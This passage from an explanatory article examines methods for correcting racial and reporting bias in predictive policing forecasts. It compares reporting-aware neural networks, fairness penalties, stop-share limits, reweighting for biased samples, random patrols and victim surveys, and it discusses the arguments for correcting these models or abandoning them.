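Wu and Frias-Martinez tried to do without known rates by having a neural network estimate them. Their model has two branches. One uses past crimes and mobile phone data on people's movements to estimate the true number of crimes in a census tract the next day. The other uses census data to estimate the tract's reporting rate. For property crime, this branch uses the poverty and unemployment rates. For violent crime, it uses poverty and six other characteristics, including the shares of residents who were born abroad, speak no English or have never married.

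During training, the model multiplies the two estimates and adjusts itself until the product matches the number of recorded crimes:

$$\text{recorded crimes} = \text{true crimes} \times \text{reporting rate}$$

To make forecasts, the researchers drop the second branch and use only the estimate of true crimes. A tract counts as a hotspot if its estimate is above the city's average for that day.

They trained the model on the first seven months of 2020 data from Baltimore, Minneapolis, Austin and Chicago, and tested it on the last five. They compared it mainly with the same network without the reporting branch, and also with a version that lacked the branch but was penalized for predicting different numbers of crimes per resident for different racial groups. The scores in the table are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of predicted hotspots that were correct with the share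 of real hotspots that the model found.

| F1 score | Baltimore | Minneapolis | Austin | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property crime, no correction | 0.405 | 0.543 | 0.576 | 0.362 |
| Property crime, fairness penalty | 0.403 | 0.538 | 0.575 | 0.315 |
| Property crime, reporting branch | 0.386 | 0.444 | 0.559 | 0.362 |
| Violent crime, no correction | 0.410 | 0.331 | 0.201 | 0.286 |
| Violent crime, fairness penalty | 0.372 | 0.213 | 0.090 | 0.199 |
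| Violent crime, reporting branch | 0.366 | 0.287 | 0.151 | 0.215 |

The reporting branch lowered the score by 0% to 18% for property crime and by 11% to 25% for violent crime. To judge fairness, the researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian residents with white residents on four measures in each city, for a total of 48 comparisons per type of crime. The branch narrowed the gap by at least 5% in 69% of the comparisons for property crime and 85% for violent crime. It did better than the penalty in 65% of the comparisons for property crime but only 40% for violent crime, where the penalty usually reduced accuracy more than the branch did.

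Simply leaving out the phone data achieved much of the same result. Compared with a network that used only past crimes, the reporting branch improved fairness in just 58% and 54% of comparisons, and the two had similar accuracy. Much of the branch's gain over the main comparison model may therefore only undo unfairness that the phone data introduced.

No one knows whether the model recovers true crime, because many crimes with low reporting fit the training data as well as few crimes with high reporting. The model separates the two by assuming that the census inputs affect only reporting. If poverty also affects how much crime happens, the model will attribute part of that effect to reporting. And if police recorded too much crime in a district in the past, those records still enter the model through the branch that estimates true crime.

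Another reason to doubt the result is that the model generally placed fewer minority residents in predicted hotspots. Wu and Frias-Martinez cite evidence that low-income households report less crime, so correcting for under-reporting should tend to raise forecasts in poor areas, many of which have large minority populations. The lower numbers could be right if police records overstate crime in those areas, but the researchers had no victim survey to check the reporting rates the model inferred. The lack of a survey also affects the accuracy scores, because the test counts an error when the model correctly flags a tract where nobody reported the crimes.

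### Limits on racial inequality

Other researchers leave the counts as they are and restrict the patrols. Mohler, Raje and colleagues (2018), in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, added such a restriction to a self-exciting model. Two authors of this Indianapolis study had co-founded PredPol, which declined to adopt the method.

The researchers first defined the amount of patrol that a racial group receives. For group *m*, $p_m$ is the average share of its members who live in one of the day's 50 hotspots. The unfairness *F* adds up the squared differences between every pair of groups:

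$$F = \sum_{m > m'} (p_m - p_{m'})^2$$

Fitting an ordinary self-exciting model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded crimes most probable, by maximising the log-likelihood, *L*. The penalised version maximises *L* − χ*F* instead. If χ (chi) is zero, this is the ordinary model, and a larger χ puts more weight on equal patrols. The researchers let each cell's base rate depend on the number of residents of each race, so that fitting can reduce the penalty by adjusting this dependence. The method therefore requires racial data, but no detection or reporting rates.

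The researchers trained both versions on Indianapolis crime records from 2012 and tested them on 2013, separately for assault, robbery, burglary and car theft. Under the ordinary model, Black residents received 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per person as white residents, and Hispanic residents two to four times as much. The penalty brought the groups close to equality for robbery and car theft. For assault and burglary, Black and Hispanic residents still received 20% to 35% more patrol per person than white residents, because the researchers had fixed χ in advance.

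The ordinary model was 30% to 250% more accurate than the penalised one, measured by the recorded crime in its hotspots relative to their area. The penalised hotspots still held 6 to 15 times as much crime as random places of the same size. Part of the shift was towards downtown Indianapolis. The definition of patrol is weak there because it counts only people who live in a hotspot, while officers downtown also meet shoppers, workers and visitors.

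Equal patrol per resident corrects label bias only if offending per resident is also equal. In the example with 1,000 offences in each district and equal populations, it would produce the right split even if no one knew the detection rates. If B had 3,000 offences, it would give B too little patrol. Mohler and colleagues warn that where minority residents really are victims more often, their penalty would divert police from people who need protection. They offer no way to tell which situation a city is in.

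Wheeler (2018), in *New preprint*, describes a stricter version, later published as *Allocating Police Resources While Limiting Racial Inequality* (2020). It applies after the forecast and sets a limit on the racial share of police stops. Suppose one hotspot has a forecast of 30 crimes and 90% of the people stopped there belong to minorities, while another has 28 crimes and 50%. A force that wants to reduce the disparity might choose the second. With many cells, a computer can solve the problem by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best choice within set limits. Let $c_i$ be the predicted crimes in cell *i*, $s_i$ the expected stops and $m_i$ the expected stops of minority residents, and let $x_i$ be 1 if the force chooses the cell and 0 if not. For 20 cells and a limit of 80%, the problem is roughly

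$$\text{maximise } \sum_i c_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i = 20, \quad \sum_i m_i x_i \le 0.8 \sum_i s_i x_i$$

Wheeler used New York police data in which about 90% of stops involved minorities, who made up about 70% of the population. In nearly all of the 20 cells with the most violent crime, minorities accounted for more than 95% of stops. When Wheeler limited the minority share of stops to 80%, the chosen cells had only about 55% as much crime as the unrestricted top 20. Full equality would reduce that figure further, so he suggests the more modest aim of guaranteeing that targeted patrols do not worsen the existing disparity. In *An example of soft constraints in linear programming*, he expects his fixed limit and Mohler's adjustable penalty to give very similar results.

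Wheeler calls the debate about biased crime data "a bit of a red herring", since a perfect count of crimes would still send officers mainly to minority neighbourhoods. Liberatore (2021) raises the same concern about police districting, which divides a city into patrol sectors with equal predicted risk. The point about unequal contact is sound, but biased data still distort estimates of how much crime patrols would miss if contact were made more equal. Suppose each patrol box contains 1% of its district's offences, so that a box in A has ten offences and two records, and a box in B has ten offences and half a record. Moving from eight boxes in A and two in B to five in each lowers the recorded crimes they cover from 17 to 12.5. A test would show a 26% loss, although the boxes cover 100 offences both before and after. If police recorded too little crime in A, the test would understate the loss.

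The number of stops also matters, and limiting their racial share does not limit their number. Vital City's *Weighing the Impacts of Policing* reports that stops in New York, and the racial disparities in them, fell sharply after a 2013 court ruling. Wheeler found that the minority share stayed at about 90% throughout. Both can be true because, at that share, a drop from 1,000 stops to 100 cuts the gap between minority and white residents from 800 stops to 80. Vital City adds that recent research suggests more equal exposure to police need not reduce public safety. The large loss in Wheeler's calculation comes from moving patrols away from recorded crime. A force that kept its patrols in place and made fewer stops, as Pittsburgh's policy encouraged, would avoid that loss.

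### Why an adjusted model can stay unfair

Some corrections adjust a model so that it wrongly flags the same share of innocent people in every racial group. But if designers measure those shares in police data, they see only the people whom officers chose to stop. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, proved that under certain conditions a model adjusted on such a sample remains unfair, in the whole population, to the group that police had treated more harshly.

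In an invented example, 20% of innocent people in each of two groups have some trait that the model associates with carrying a weapon. Officers stop members of group B almost at random but stop members of group A only on strong suspicion, so most of the innocent people they stop in group A have the trait.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people with the trait, among those stopped | 80% | 20% |
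| Share of people with the trait whom the adjusted model flags | 25% | 100% |
| Innocent people flagged, among those stopped | 20% | 20% |
| Innocent people with the trait, whole city | 20% | 20% |
| Innocent people flagged, whole city | 5% | 20% |

On the police data the model looks perfectly fair. To get there, the designer had to make it lenient towards group A, whose innocent members looked unusually suspicious in the sample. Applied to the whole city, it flags innocent members of B four times as often. In general, the gap that remains is

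$$\Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

where Δ (delta) for each group is the share of innocent people the model flags in the sample minus the share it flags in the city. Here that is 15 percentage points for A and zero for B. An ordinary held-out test cannot reveal the gap, because the people in it were also chosen by officers. The gap disappears if police selected both groups in the same way.

Kallus and Zhou applied this to New York's records of stops, training a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon. Among people who were stopped, the adjusted model targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. Across the whole city, they estimated that it would target 11% of innocent non-Hispanic white people, 14% of innocent Black people, 15% of innocent Black Hispanic people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people.

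Kallus and Zhou's remedy is to weight each stop before measuring the mistakes. If a precinct has 10% of a group's members but 40% of the group's stops, each of those stops gets a weight of one quarter. This requires data on the whole population, which they took from the census. It also requires that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those the police stopped are no more likely to carry a weapon than those they didn't stop. For the New York estimates, Kallus and Zhou further assumed that, within a precinct and racial group, the people stopped resembled everyone else in sex and in the reasons for suspicion. That is doubtful because officers usually stop people for how they look or behave, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

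Equalising false alarms has the same problem in place-based forecasts, because a false alarm there is a flagged cell where police recorded no crime. Three of the four fairness measures in Wu and Frias-Martinez's test depend on recorded crime in this way. The Indianapolis penalty avoids the problem because it uses census counts of residents. Its weakness is that it assumes equal patrols are the right goal.

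### Ways to detect the error

One possible check is to leave whole areas out of the training data and test whether a model can forecast them from their other characteristics, such as housing and shops. PredPol's original formula cannot do this, because it estimates each box's base rate from that box's own past. For models that can, a large error in one area suggests that its crime or policing is unusual. But the check misses any bias that follows a regular pattern. Suppose ten districts have equal crime, and police find 20% of offences in the five poor ones and 5% in the five wealthy ones. A model trained on eight of them will predict four times as many records in poor districts as in wealthy ones, and its forecasts of records in the other two will be exactly right.

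Sending some patrols to randomly chosen places gives better evidence. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) explains that a model borrowed from earthquake research works less well for crime because, for earthquakes, "you have seismographs everywhere". Random patrols are an attempt to get similar, though sparser, coverage. They produce records from every area at a known rate of police presence, so an analyst can compare areas without first correcting for where officers chose to go.

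The main drawback of random patrols is the time they take. Suppose a patrol in one area finds an incident on 10% of visits. By the usual statistical standards, a force would need about 200 random patrols in each area to have a good chance of detecting that another area's rate was 20%, and about 3,800 if it was 12%. A force could run that many patrols in a few large districts but not in thousands of cells. Random patrols also cannot correct for differences in what officers find on each visit, and neither can the filter that Ensign and colleagues proposed.

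A survey of residents does not depend on what officers see, so even one too small to correct a map can test a model's assumptions. Bogotá's survey of 10,000 people would include about 1,200 victims if 12% of respondents had experienced a crime, an average of only 63 in each of the city's 19 districts. But an analyst could use a reporting-aware model to divide the districts into a half with higher estimated reporting and a half with lower, then check whether the roughly 600 victims in the first half reported crimes more often than the roughly 600 in the second. This check would address the main gap in Wu and Frias-Martinez's test.

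Where no survey exists, an analyst may still be able to find records that look odd. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues tested a method for this on Mexico City's crime records in November 2026. For each of the 1,058 areas, the method builds a profile of when crimes happened, what kinds they were, how long people took to report them and how the pattern changed over time. A neural network then finds the 32 areas most similar to that area. Most of them are not neighbours, and half are more than 10.7 kilometres away. The area's score measures how much its profile differs from the weighted average of those 32.

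The researchers flagged the 5% of areas with the highest scores, or 53 areas. They then varied the number of similar areas used for comparison between 10 and 45, and 45 of the 53 were flagged every time. The five areas with the highest scores all had fewer records than their peers. One of them, in the borough of Miguel Hidalgo, had 36 records, when 80 would be expected based on its peers.

The researchers excluded areas with fewer than 30 records, and the five top-ranked areas had only 32 to 45 each over about nine years. That averages fewer than two records for each hour of the day, so chance alone can make an area's profile look strange. Changing the number of peers does not test for this, because the records stay the same. A better test would be to split the records by year into two halves and check whether the same areas stood out in both.

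Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues had no independent data to confirm that a flagged area under-reports, and they acknowledge that the method may miss a distortion that similar areas share. The method is also limited in detecting over-policing because its profiles consist of proportions. If officers in A found four times as many offences as officers in B, with the same mix of offences at the same hours, the two profiles would be identical. The researchers compare the number of records separately, but a high count could come from more crime as easily as from more police.

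### Correction or abandonment

Some critics conclude that no correction is good enough and that police should not use such forecasts to direct patrols. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* argues that an algorithm like PredPol "calcifies" existing bias and also increases it. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes a related criticism, that fairness rules are insufficient when the underlying data are unavoidably biased. The tests support the critics' argument. Dividing by detection rates requires rates that nobody has measured, the reporting-aware model infers rates that nobody has checked, and equal patrols are correct only under a disputed assumption about offending.

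The 2025 paper bases its criticism partly on the simulation by Chapman and colleagues, in which a model produced hotspots from random crime. The simulation is weaker support for the criticism, because leaving discovered incidents out of the training data would have prevented those hotspots.

Defenders of these models reply that a police force has to send its officers somewhere. According to UChicago Crime Lab's *Workforce Allocation Summary* (2023), most American cities allocate officers based on the wishes and intuition of a few decision-makers, often with political and unequal results. In parts of Chicago, residents can wait hours for an officer after an emergency call, sometimes even when the call is about violence. Vital City reports that some callers there falsely mention a gun to get a faster response, so poor service can itself distort the records. In *Optimal and Fair Spatial Siting*,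 Wheeler argues that an algorithm can at least be adjusted, provided people first define what they mean by fair.

The two sides are partly discussing different decisions. The Crime Lab's example concerns how many officers should be available to answer calls, which requires only a forecast of calls. The critics' case is strongest against using forecasts to send officers to look for offences, especially ones like drug possession. A police force could stop using forecasts for that purpose and still use them to decide how many officers it needs to answer calls.

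They do disagree about patrols meant to prevent violence. Victims report much of this violence, and the Pittsburgh experiment found that patrols in predicted hotspots reduced it with very few arrests. Without the forecasts, some residents might lose that protection, and commanders would choose places from the same records or from memory, as they can in cities that have banned the software. But this does not show that commanders would choose better with a corrected forecast. To find out, a force would have to try both methods and compare the results using evidence that does not depend on patrols, such as a victim survey or hospital records of injuries. None of the corrections has been tested this way.
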